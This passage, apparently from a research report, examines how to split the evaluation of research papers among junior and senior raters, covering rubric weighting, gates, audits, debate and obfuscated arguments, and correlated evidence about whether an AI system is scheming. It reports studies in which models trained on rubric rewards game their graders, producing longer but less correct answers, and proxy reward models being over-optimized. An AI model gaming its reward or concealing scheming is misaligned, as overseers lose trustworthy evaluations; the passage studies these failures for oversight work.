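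The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models may write ideas that hold up better. But the study also tested how well human reviewers predict results, and newer models do not improve that.

### Experts may not know their own rules

A senior rater can write a judgment into a rubric only if they know what it depends on. For *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals that AI systems developed from patents. The researchers tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, match each expert's scores exactly, mostly by adjusting it with a few examples of that expert's scoring.

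| Question | Scores the model matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Technical validity | 36% |
| Market size | 34% |
| Specificity | 33% |
| Competitive advantage | 10% |
| Whether customers need the product | 6% |
| Innovativeness | 4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model learns a question more easily when the proposal's text contains the answer. The results for technical validity and innovativeness fit this explanation, but market size was one of the easiest questions even though it also requires outside knowledge. The 4% for innovativeness is suspiciously low, because random scores would do better on any scale of up to 20 points. The model was probably using a different part of the scale from the experts, for example by being consistently too generous. That would be a calibration fault, and would not show that innovativeness is impossible to learn.

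Two other findings are more worrying for anyone writing a rubric. When Lin and colleagues gave the model the experts' own written criteria as well as their professional background, its accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote these criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalizing their decisions. And when experts rated some proposals again three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although the rest moved by just one point. These were business proposals rather than research, and the model was small and old, but a senior rater's rubric for importance could also describe rules that the rater doesn't follow.

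### Dividing novelty into a search and a comparison

Separate ratings can contain information that an overall rating hides. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, compared with 0.07 to 0.23 for their importance ratings. The novelty ratings apparently reflected something the researchers valued, but the models' overall preferences gave novelty almost no weight and closely followed importance. Many of the researchers' preferences came from one person, so this result may partly reflect that person's taste.

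To find out whether AI models were proposing new ideas in machine-learning experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, started with a literature search. An AI model with web access looked for the parts of each of 540 entries in earlier work and put the entry into one of four classes:

- Tuned: the entry follows a known recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- Composed: it combines published parts in a way that nobody has published.
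- Modified: it changes the structure of at least one published part.
- Invented: at least one part does not exist in the literature.

None of the entries, including those by human experts, counted as invented. Of the experts' entries, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified.

A junior or assisted rater could do most of this work by looking things up. Deciding what counts as a part and when a change is structural still takes judgment. A search can disprove a claim of novelty by finding the earlier paper, but a rater who finds nothing may only have used the wrong search terms. The classes don't measure value, because a new combination of familiar parts can matter more than an invention that nobody needs. The senior rater is left with the narrower question of whether the paper's difference from the five closest papers is worth having.

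### Dividing importance into forecasts

Importance mixes predictions with values. For the invented lie detector, a rater could ask:

1. Will the probe still work on a leading model released next year?
2. Will another laboratory use it within two years?
3. If both happen, how much better off will people be?

The first two questions will have definite answers if someone fixes the test, the model and the deadline in advance. Raters can state probabilities, and an organiser can score them later by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A rater who gave 70% to something that happened would score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one who gave 40% would score 0.36. Over many forecasts, the scores would show which raters predict well, whatever their seniority.

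The third question remains a judgment. This matches the two largest causes of disagreement that *TASTE* identified, which were different expectations about facts and different weights. Forecasts could eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but not those about weights.

Forecasts about single experiments are quicker to score. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the results of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same project. Using the previous result as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs meant that the lowest achievable error was about 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between those two figures. A junior rater could take the same test, and an organiser would know the score within days.

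Importance usually takes longer to show. Some outcomes also depend on fashion or on whether a laboratory has money to spare. In alignment research, it may be impossible to observe the outcome safely.

### Citations as a record of taste

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat a paper's importance as its potential impact, which they define as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive. They trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. The model had to pick the more cited paper using their titles, abstracts and dates.

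It was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 69.7% before this training and 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. It scored 83.1% on pairs of papers from 2025, published after the training period, so what it learned carried over to newer work. But as in *TASTE*, the large gaps between the papers make these pairs easier than ordinary choices.

In one example, the model ranked a paper on an optimisation method above one on generating training data, with the explanation that such methods stay useful for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations but weak evidence of whether the paper is good. Gong and colleagues object that citations also depend on a journal's prestige and on who knows the authors, and that they take years to accumulate, so they prefer to train models on which journal accepted a paper. Their models outperformed general-purpose AI models in all eight social sciences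 studied, with accuracy on the four-tier task ranging from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The researchers acknowledge, though, that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and established ideas.

### Taste measured by results

*TastyBench* uses the term "tactical taste" for skill at designing experiments and interpreting their results, as distinct from choosing the problem. *TasteVal* measures only tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight machine-learning problems and had the AI model under test, or a human expert, describe experiments in words. The same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill mattered less. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

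One study recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. It measured taste by dividing the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score by the processor time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, a model would need about 17 hours of processor time to match a result that took the expert 40. An average attempt by a model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

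AI models did better than the best human attempts on *TasteVal* but little better than chance on *TASTE*. The models were different, but the gap is probably due more to the tests. *TasteVal* gives credit for whatever works, while *TASTE* gives credit for agreeing with researchers who often disagree with each other. A low score on *TASTE* can therefore mean that a model has poor taste or that there was no stable taste to match.

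*TasteVal* also covers the easier part of taste, since its problems have a clear score that is quick to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the performance of two models roughly halved, although with so few problems this could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A junior rater could apply the human habit as a rule, which suggests that some of taste is good practice that nobody has written down.

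### Is taste learnable?

Three results support the case that taste can be learned: the citation model's success on later papers, Gong and colleagues' success with publication records, and the models' performance on *TasteVal*. None of these systems needed a senior researcher to explain what good taste is. In Gong and colleagues' study, models that learned directly from past decisions reached 55% to 59% in management, while one trained to reason step by step reached only 40%. This fits an old argument that experts know more than they can say. If that argument is right, juniors might learn taste faster from hundreds of past decisions than from a rubric.

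The case against this method is that a model can learn to predict a field's choices without learning to choose well. A model trained on 19th-century physics papers would probably have learned to favour work on the luminiferous aether. Fields also change their standards. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, it was 46.7% accurate on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones. And the method needs a long record of decisions, which AI safety does not yet have.

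People and models can also learn to make judgments that nobody can check. Someone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, and can disprove a claim of novelty by finding an earlier paper with the same idea. No outcome or earlier paper can settle how much novelty should matter relative to usefulness, and learning to imitate a field's usual answer doesn't show that the answer is right.

This leaves senior raters with a smaller and less secure role in the split than the proposal gives them. They may still be better at choosing which problems to work on, but *TasteVal* does not measure that skill. When Gong and colleagues tested a similar skill, editors did only slightly better than doctoral students and postdocs.

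## How should verdicts be combined and senior time spent?

Once raters have answered the separate questions about a paper, someone has to turn the answers into a decision. An organiser can take a weighted sum of them, treat some of them as gates (components a paper must pass before anything else counts), or give the reports to a senior rater who judges the whole paper. The choice affects which papers succeed and how much senior time splitting the evaluation saves.

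### Sums and gates

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 test replies in the invented lie-detector paper also appear in the probe's training data. With this leak, the probe may only have learned those replies, so its 94% accuracy is poor evidence that it would detect new lies. A second paper has no leak, but its question is less interesting. The weights and scores below are made up.

| Component | Weight | Leaky paper | Dull paper |
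|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs and gives the published result | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The statistics recompute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The citations support the claims | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No test data appear in the training data | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The work is new | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The work matters | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted score** | | **74%** | **72%** |

The leaky paper wins. Giving the leak item more weight would reverse the order, but pushing the leaky paper below 50% would take a weight of about 7, and every paper without a leak would then get 47% of the marks just for that.

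A gate multiplies the sum instead of adding to it:

score = g × weighted sum

Here g is 1 if the paper passes and 0 if it fails, so the leaky paper scores 0 and the dull one keeps its 72%. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly softer version to train AI models. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them.

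Sums can also give too much credit when one item depends on another that has failed. The leaky paper earns 20% for code that reproduces the published result, although the leak makes that result nearly worthless. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) records which criteria depend on which and reduces the credit for an item when its prerequisite has failed.

Weights can also mislead the people who set them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally to the total. If every paper scores between 0.9 and 1 for clarity but anywhere from 0 to 1 for novelty, novelty will decide most of the ranking.

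These faults matter more when the score is a reward, because a system in training can learn which items are easiest to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, using the same rubric items but combining them in different ways. An AI judge then scored its answers on separate criteria that doctors had written.

| How training combined the items | Score on the doctors' criteria |
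|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Groups of items that must all hold | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads all the items | 36.7 |

With the weighted sum, the model's score on the kind of rubric it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its answers became four times as long and often made the most important advice hard to find. When the untrained model's answers were edited, naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, which helps explain the change. Changing the weights did not help.

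Neither alternative returned the model to its starting level, and combining the original items differently recovered little on science questions. Another variant in the same study gave partial credit for each group and did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the benefit seems to come from not rewarding each item separately rather than from strictness.

Gates suit faults like a leak, which would ruin the conclusion however good the rest of the paper is, rather than faults like a wrong date in a citation. A paper that fails a gate need not be rejected, since the fault may be fixable. In the leaky paper, the 400 replies could be removed and the probe tested on the other 600.

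### Learning the rule from reviewers

A good rule for combining scores is hard to write by hand. In 2013, the AI conference AAAI had reviewers score papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria and told them to strongly accept any paper with at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) points out that a clearly written paper could qualify even if it was below average in every other respect. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

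Letting each reviewer set the weights has its own problem, called commensuration bias. Reviewers who agree about a paper's novelty and its experiments may still disagree about which matters more, so the verdict depends partly on who reviews the paper.

Noothigattu and colleagues tried to learn one rule from the whole community. They used 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. Reviewers had scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and had also given an overall recommendation on the same scale. The researchers looked for the function f that minimises

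Σ |y − f(x)|

over all the reviews, where x is the set of five scores and y is the reviewer's recommendation. They required only that a paper with higher scores on every criterion never gets a lower recommendation, so f did not have to be a weighted sum.

They chose absolute differences because these make f behave like a median, which is hard to manipulate. Suppose two reviewers recommend 1 and 0. A rule based on squared differences gives the average, 0.5, and the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by claiming to recommend 2. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, among the family of measures they considered, only the sum of absolute differences meets three conditions:

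- If every reviewer gives a paper the same recommendation, the rule gives it too.
- A paper with better recommendations never ends up below one with worse recommendations.
- Reviewers cannot pull the result closer to their own view by misreporting it.

The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all reviewers give a given paper the same criterion scores. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) argues that the protection against misreporting does not hold in more realistic settings.

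The learned rule partly added up scores and partly applied thresholds. Technical quality and significance had a strong, roughly linear effect on the recommendation. Writing and relevance mattered mainly at the extremes, where very bad writing hurt a paper and excellent writing helped it.

The learned rule would have accepted 79.2% of the 649 papers that the conference accepted and replaced the other 135 or so. Nobody knows whether the replacements were better. A rule learned this way makes reviewers more consistent with their community, but it also copies the community's mistakes. Each reviewer gave both the criterion scores and the recommendation, so the rule might work less well if juniors scored technical quality and seniors scored significance.

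### Reading the parts before judging the whole

A senior rater who reads the component reports can notice a problem that no rule anticipated. But in studies of hiring and university admissions, a fixed formula has generally predicted performance better than experts who combine the same information in their heads.

An early example suggests using both the average of separate scores and an overall judgment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman changed the Israeli army's recruit interviews in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and the simple average of these scores predicted later performance better than an overall impression from an unstructured interview. An overall impression formed after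 scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

The article recommends rating each part on its own evidence and discussing the whole only after all the ratings are in. It advises against explicit weights, but suggests that decision-makers look first at any part that could decide the verdict alone. That amounts to a few pass-or-fail checks followed by a senior's reading. The army could later see how its recruits performed, but research seldom provides such a clear outcome.

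Evidence from science is thinner and mostly about whether raters agree. NIH once declined to adopt separate ratings because nobody had compared them with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore had people rate conference talks either once overall or on five criteria. In four of six sessions, raters agreed more when they rated the criteria separately. Agreement was also slightly higher for posters, but that difference could be due to chance. At ACL 2023, by contrast, two separate scores were no more consistent than the single score that related conferences used.

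Senior raters who give an overall judgment also weight the parts, even if they never state the weights. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analysed 71,651 grant applications that NIH panels discussed between 2010 and 2013. The score for methods predicted the overall score best, followed by the score for significance. NIH now wants importance to count most, and its guide (NIH, 2025) tells reviewers not to average the separate scores. An organiser who records both the component scores and the overall judgment can check whether senior raters are weighing the parts as intended.

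### How raters' mistakes add up

Gates make raters' mistakes costly, because one wrong fail is enough to stop a sound paper. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a paper must pass ten gates, and at each one a junior rater wrongly fails sound work 3% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the share of sound papers that pass is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

If 10 of 100 papers have a fatal fault and the junior catches 80% of them, the gates will stop 8 bad papers and about 24 sound ones.

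The organiser could fail a paper only when two juniors fail it on the same item. If they work independently, they would both wrongly fail a given item 0.03² = 0.09% of the time, so 99% of sound papers would pass. However, they would both notice a real fault only 0.8² = 64% of the time.

Escalating disagreements to a senior rater avoids most of this trade-off. The table assumes that the senior is always right.

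| Rule | Sound papers that pass | Real faults caught | Items escalated per sound paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One junior decides | 74% | 80% | 0 |
| Two juniors must agree on a fail | 99% | 64% | 0 |
| A second junior rechecks each fail, and a senior settles disagreements | 99% | 80% | 0.29 |
| Two juniors check everything, and a senior settles disagreements | 99% | 96% | 0.58 |

Rechecking only the failed items takes little time, since the second junior looks at an average of 0.3 items per sound paper instead of ten. Having both juniors check everything makes sense if missing a fault is much worse than using more junior time.

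Real raters' mistakes are not independent. If half of the wrong fails come from an instruction that misleads every junior, two juniors will agree on a wrong fail at least 1.5% of the time, and only about 86% of sound papers will pass. Mistakes can also cluster on certain papers, such as badly written ones, which leaves fewer wrong fails among the others. If one junior's wrong fails at all ten gates fell on the same papers, 97% of sound papers would pass every gate.

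The 3% is also optimistic. In Chauvin and colleagues' study, first-time reviewers wrongly failed 5% of adequate reports on trial registration, their best item. Ten gates with that error rate would let through only 60% of sound papers. An organiser should therefore use few gates and measure how often juniors fail sound work at each one.

### When the split saves senior time

The senior hours that the split saves per paper are

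h − (e + a·h + R/n).

Here h is the time a senior would need for the checkable items, e is the time spent on escalations, a is the audited share (the fraction of junior verdicts that a senior re-checks), R is the hours needed to write the rubric, and n is the number of papers that share it. Illustrative values are h = 3, e = 0.75, a = 0.1 and R = 30. This value of R is in line with the tens of hours that each PaperBench rubric took.

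| Papers sharing the rubric | Senior hours saved per paper |
|---|---|
| 1 | −28.05 |
| 16 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.65 |
| No limit | 1.95 |

Splitting the evaluation breaks even at about 16 papers. Raters can use the same instructions for a question such as "Does the code run?" on thousands of papers. A rubric for one experiment is worth writing only if there are many attempts at the same problem, which is common when developers train AI systems.

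With 100 papers, escalations take more time than the rubric does. If e doubles to 1.5 hours, the saving falls from 1.65 hours to 0.9, and the break-even point rises to 25 papers. If e reached 2.7 hours, the split would save nothing even if the rubric took no time. Disagreements between juniors need not take this long. The earlier table has 0.58 escalated items per sound paper, which would take under 10 minutes at 15 minutes per item. Most of e would probably come from items that neither junior could settle.

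The formula leaves out some senior work, including training juniors and reading their reports. If reading the reports takes 15 minutes per paper, the saving with 100 papers falls to 1.4 hours.

### Cheap checks first, or importance first?

Suppose 100 papers arrive. Junior checks take an hour per paper and would rule out 10% of them. A senior reading summaries would spend 10 minutes per paper and rule out the 60% that clearly don't matter.

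| Order | Junior hours | Senior hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checks first | 100 | 15 |
| Importance first | 40 | 16.7 |

Starting with importance adds less than two senior hours and saves 60 junior hours. Starting with the checks makes more sense if a program can run them for almost nothing.

Even senior raters judge importance unreliably, so if raters start with importance, a quick look by one senior rater should remove only the most clearly unimportant research.

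Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated a conference that mixes the two orders:

1. An AI system turns back the weakest fifth of papers for unclear writing or basic errors of reasoning.
2. Twenty people rank a short summary of each remaining paper, in sets of ten. Every submission supplies one of its authors as a reader, who needs no seniority.
3. The top 30% of all submissions get three full reviews, which check whether the paper delivers what its summary claims. A confirmed flaw removes the paper.

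In the simulation, this took 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of the current 6. It accepted 95.5% of papers whose true rank was between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the current system. Of the hours spent on full reviews, 82% went to papers that the conference accepted, up from 24.5%.

These figures rest on the untested assumption that one reader's ranking of a summary is as informative as a full review. When Arbuzov and colleagues made the rankings three times as noisy, the share accepted fell to 85.8%, which is still better than now. "True rank" in the model means the judgment that readers share, so the simulation can't detect a bias they all have.

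Some conferences have staged their reviewing more simply. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) recommends two phases, in which papers that do badly in the first are rejected and the others get at least two more reviewers. This concentrates effort on papers near the acceptance line. But organisers have to chase reviewers twice, and authors rejected in the first phase can't reply to reviews they think are wrong.

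### What to escalate and how much to audit

An item is worth escalating only if the senior's answer could change the decision. Once a senior has confirmed the leak, nobody needs to ask whether the same paper describes a source fairly. NIH similarly tells reviewers in panel meetings not to mention a team's expertise and resources if these are adequate. Juniors can also save time by sending the relevant evidence with the question, such as the line of code that differs from the text.

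Escalation can't catch a mistake that no junior notices, so the organiser also needs an audit, in which a senior re-checks a random sample of junior verdicts, preferably without seeing them first. If a share q of the verdicts is wrong, an audit of m verdicts has a chance of

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

of finding at least one mistake. For a 95% chance, the audit needs to be this large:

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Verdicts to audit |
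|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

An audit's ability to detect errors depends on the number of verdicts audited, not the percentage. Auditing 10% of 100 papers gives ten verdicts on each item, and if 5% of verdicts are wrong, there is only a 40% chance that those ten include an error. Arbuzov and colleagues propose auditing 5% of the papers that their AI system turns back, but at the scale of NeurIPS 2026 that means about 300 papers.

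Finding one mistake is also weak evidence of how common mistakes are. If an audit of 100 verdicts finds five wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

Missed faults are especially hard to find by random audit. Suppose 5% of papers have a certain fault and juniors miss a fifth of them. Only about 1% of the papers they pass will have the fault, so a senior would need to re-check about 280 passed papers to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the organiser instead plants the fault in sound papers, juniors need to judge only 14 of these to give the same chance of seeing at least one miss.

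## What can go wrong although every part passes?

Audits and planted faults show how often junior raters give wrong answers, but the verdict on the paper can be wrong even if every answer is correct.

### Some parts stay as hard as the whole

Bowkis and colleagues expect that breaking up a hard question will leave some hard pieces. Their example is assessing whether a new AI system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Part of this is deciding how relevant an experiment is, and researchers may have run it on a model organism, a model deliberately given a fault for study. A junior rater can confirm that the code ran and the numbers are right, but someone still has to decide what a small model trained to deceive shows about a more capable one that nobody trained to deceive, and experts may disagree. If that person overrates the experiment, every assessment that relies on it could be wrong.

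Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. Whether one experiment is relevant is at least a narrower question than whether a system is safe, and a senior rater who doesn't have to rerun the code has more time to think about it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is doubtful about how far techniques for helping people evaluate AI output can go. For example, it seems hard to use them to help average crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory.

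### Judges who see one step each

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested an extreme version of the split, called factored evaluation, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge estimated how likely one step was to hold, for example how likely the main claim was to be true if all the smaller claims were. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

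Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges assessed the steps, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and with a different pass mark the procedure accepted 9 false claims. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

In eight of those nine cases, judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the reviewer wanted people to see its politics. The reviewer actually wanted them to see its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, so they had no passage to quote when the problem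 was missing evidence.

Some true claims failed because their support was spread too thinly. In one review, a paragraph as a whole made it clear that the film was good, but no single sentence did. A paper whose case rests on many small results could fail in the same way if each rater saw only one result.

This was a small experiment on film reviews, and Ought expected clearer instructions and larger trees of claims to improve the results. But research papers, too, often draw conclusions that their true statements don't fully support. The organiser of a split evaluation could add a question about whether the other answers, taken together, support the paper's conclusion. A senior rater would usually have to answer it.

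### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano describe a harder problem in *Debate update*. They studied debate, in which two people or AI systems argue for different answers to a question that a judge can't answer alone. The debaters break their arguments into smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which both debaters know is wrong although neither can find the mistake.

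They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematical tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but could not reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

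Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise this trick. But they were able to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these were much harder to tell from honest arguments. The method is to keep adding plausible claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, a debater defending a wrong answer has several false claims to build on, without needing to know which ones are false.

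Checking a small random sample of steps will probably miss a single error. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a rater who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The other 95% of the time, the rater sees only correct steps, just as they would in an argument with no errors. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if they could find a single flaw in it, or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few flaws.

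Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer the best reply so far. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. An estimator that suspects a mistake somewhere can give many claims low probabilities without knowing which is false. If the prover can't show that a particular probability is too low, the estimator wins.

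Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.)

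In research evaluation, this would put more of the burden on authors, because a reviewer who suspects a flaw in a long argument could ask for more evidence instead of having to find the flaw. For the invented lie detector, the authors might add tests on several independent sets of lies, so that the conclusion would still hold if one set were bad. But the theorem assumes that human judgment settles the smallest questions, and it doesn't show how many real research arguments are stable.

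### Ten papers with the same weakness

A fault can also lie across papers, where a rater who evaluates one paper at a time won't see it. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that an AI system is not scheming. If the system is in fact scheming, each paper has a 0.3 chance of misleading its readers. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million.

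Suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, for example that a certain theory of how AI systems behave is right. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, all ten papers mislead. The chance that they all mislead is then at least 10%, about 17,000 times as high as if each misled independently. Each paper can still have a 30% chance of misleading when judged alone, so a rater who scored every paper accurately would miss the difference.

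This can greatly change the final assessment. Suppose experts initially gave a 20% chance that the system was scheming, and that all ten papers would be reassuring if it wasn't. The chance of scheming after reading them is

(0.2 × m) / (0.2 × m + 0.8),

where m is the chance that all ten papers mislead. If the papers are independent, the result is about 1 in 680,000. With the shared assumption, it is about 1 in 41.

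The link between the papers is also hard to see by comparing any two of them. In this example, two papers would both mislead about 14% of the time, compared with 9% if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated.

Bowkis and colleagues identify several sources of such correlations. Papers may share methods and assumptions, reviewers may share biases, and AI agents may share training data and the same underlying model. Reading only a few key papers makes it easier to see how they depend on each other, but readers then have to trust whoever chose them.

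A junior rater can do part of this work by recording which models, datasets, methods and stated assumptions each paper uses. Senior raters could then concentrate on whatever many papers share. In the example, an eleventh paper would leave the 10% risk unchanged if it relied on the same assumption, but would reduce it to about 3% if it did not and had its own independent 0.3 chance of misleading. A list of shared features could therefore help the organiser decide which research to request next, although it would not include assumptions that nobody has noticed.

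Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies. The new studies would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from them. People would have less to check, but if the original conclusions share a mistake, new studies that reproduce it would still score well.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

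The checks can also change the research, because researchers respond to rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Effort on one task makes effort on another harder, so tying pay strongly to the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

One example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers might not even teach the tested skills better. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher was caught giving pupils answers to a statewide test.

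Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and the value of the research is the hours spent making it pass checks multiplied by the hours spent choosing and understanding the problem. An even split produces 20 × 20 = 400. If the employer pays a bonus for passed checks and nothing for work on the problem, and both kinds of work are equally tiring, the researcher has a reason to spend all 40 hours on the checks, which would reduce the value to 40 × 0 = 0. A fixed wage gives the researcher no reason to favour either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task.

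Real researchers usually care about their problem, so the change would be less extreme. Training an AI system still strengthens whatever raises its score, whether or not the research improves, even though the system has no working week to divide.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks in another. The proposal divides the rating of research, but a developer could also divide its production by training one AI system intensively to run experiments correctly and another, with weaker rewards, to choose the experiments. If one system does both jobs and its reward comes mostly from the checks, separate raters won't remove the problem.

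### Better scores, worse answers

Experiments on AI systems show this happening with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and science questions. One AI grader marked the rubric items and supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models also marked the answers, but its marks were not used in training. This let the researchers tell graders' mistakes from faults in the rubric.

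Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, made mistakes more often as training continued. Among items for which the medical model had newly earned credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to pass an item with two requirements when the answer met only one. Graders also gave credit for claims that they had inferred but the answer had not made. Junior raters could make the same mistakes, and putting only one requirement in each item should prevent some of them.

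The stronger grader did not solve the other problem. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged the answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers on a seven-point scale:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
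|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 8.6% depended on whether its claims were true or it avoided something undesirable. Adding material therefore raised scores more than removing errors did. Listing what a good answer or paper should contain is easier than listing every way one could mislead. For example, a paper can pass a check that it discusses its limitations by listing only harmless ones.

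The evidence is limited because all the judges were AI models, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each main version only once, and they did not test whether changing the balance of items would fix the problem. But the result is similar to that of the medical model whose answers became four times as long when training used a weighted sum.

### Fresh feedback on experiment plans

One response is to keep asking experts for new judgments as the system changes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on alignment research. They trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to read a research proposal and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing.

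The "expert" was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model used in place of a person. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the plans' average score by 18 points, but it needed far more expert judgments than people could supply. Ye and Benton therefore used a reward model based on Haiku 4.5 as a proxy for the expert. Both the proxy's scores and the expert's rose at first, but after a few hundred training steps, the proxy's scores could keep rising while the expert's fell. This is called over-optimization.

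In one version of the method, the researchers stopped training when the expert's scores fell, collected new expert feedback and used it to rewrite the proxy's grading instructions. In another, they collected feedback at fixed intervals and retrained the proxy on it.

| Method for experiment plans | Share of the 18-point gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Original proxy, stopped when the expert's scores fell | 39% |
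| Proxy with a rubric, updated after over-optimization | About 35% |
| Proxy retrained on the expert's written feedback and scores | 100% |

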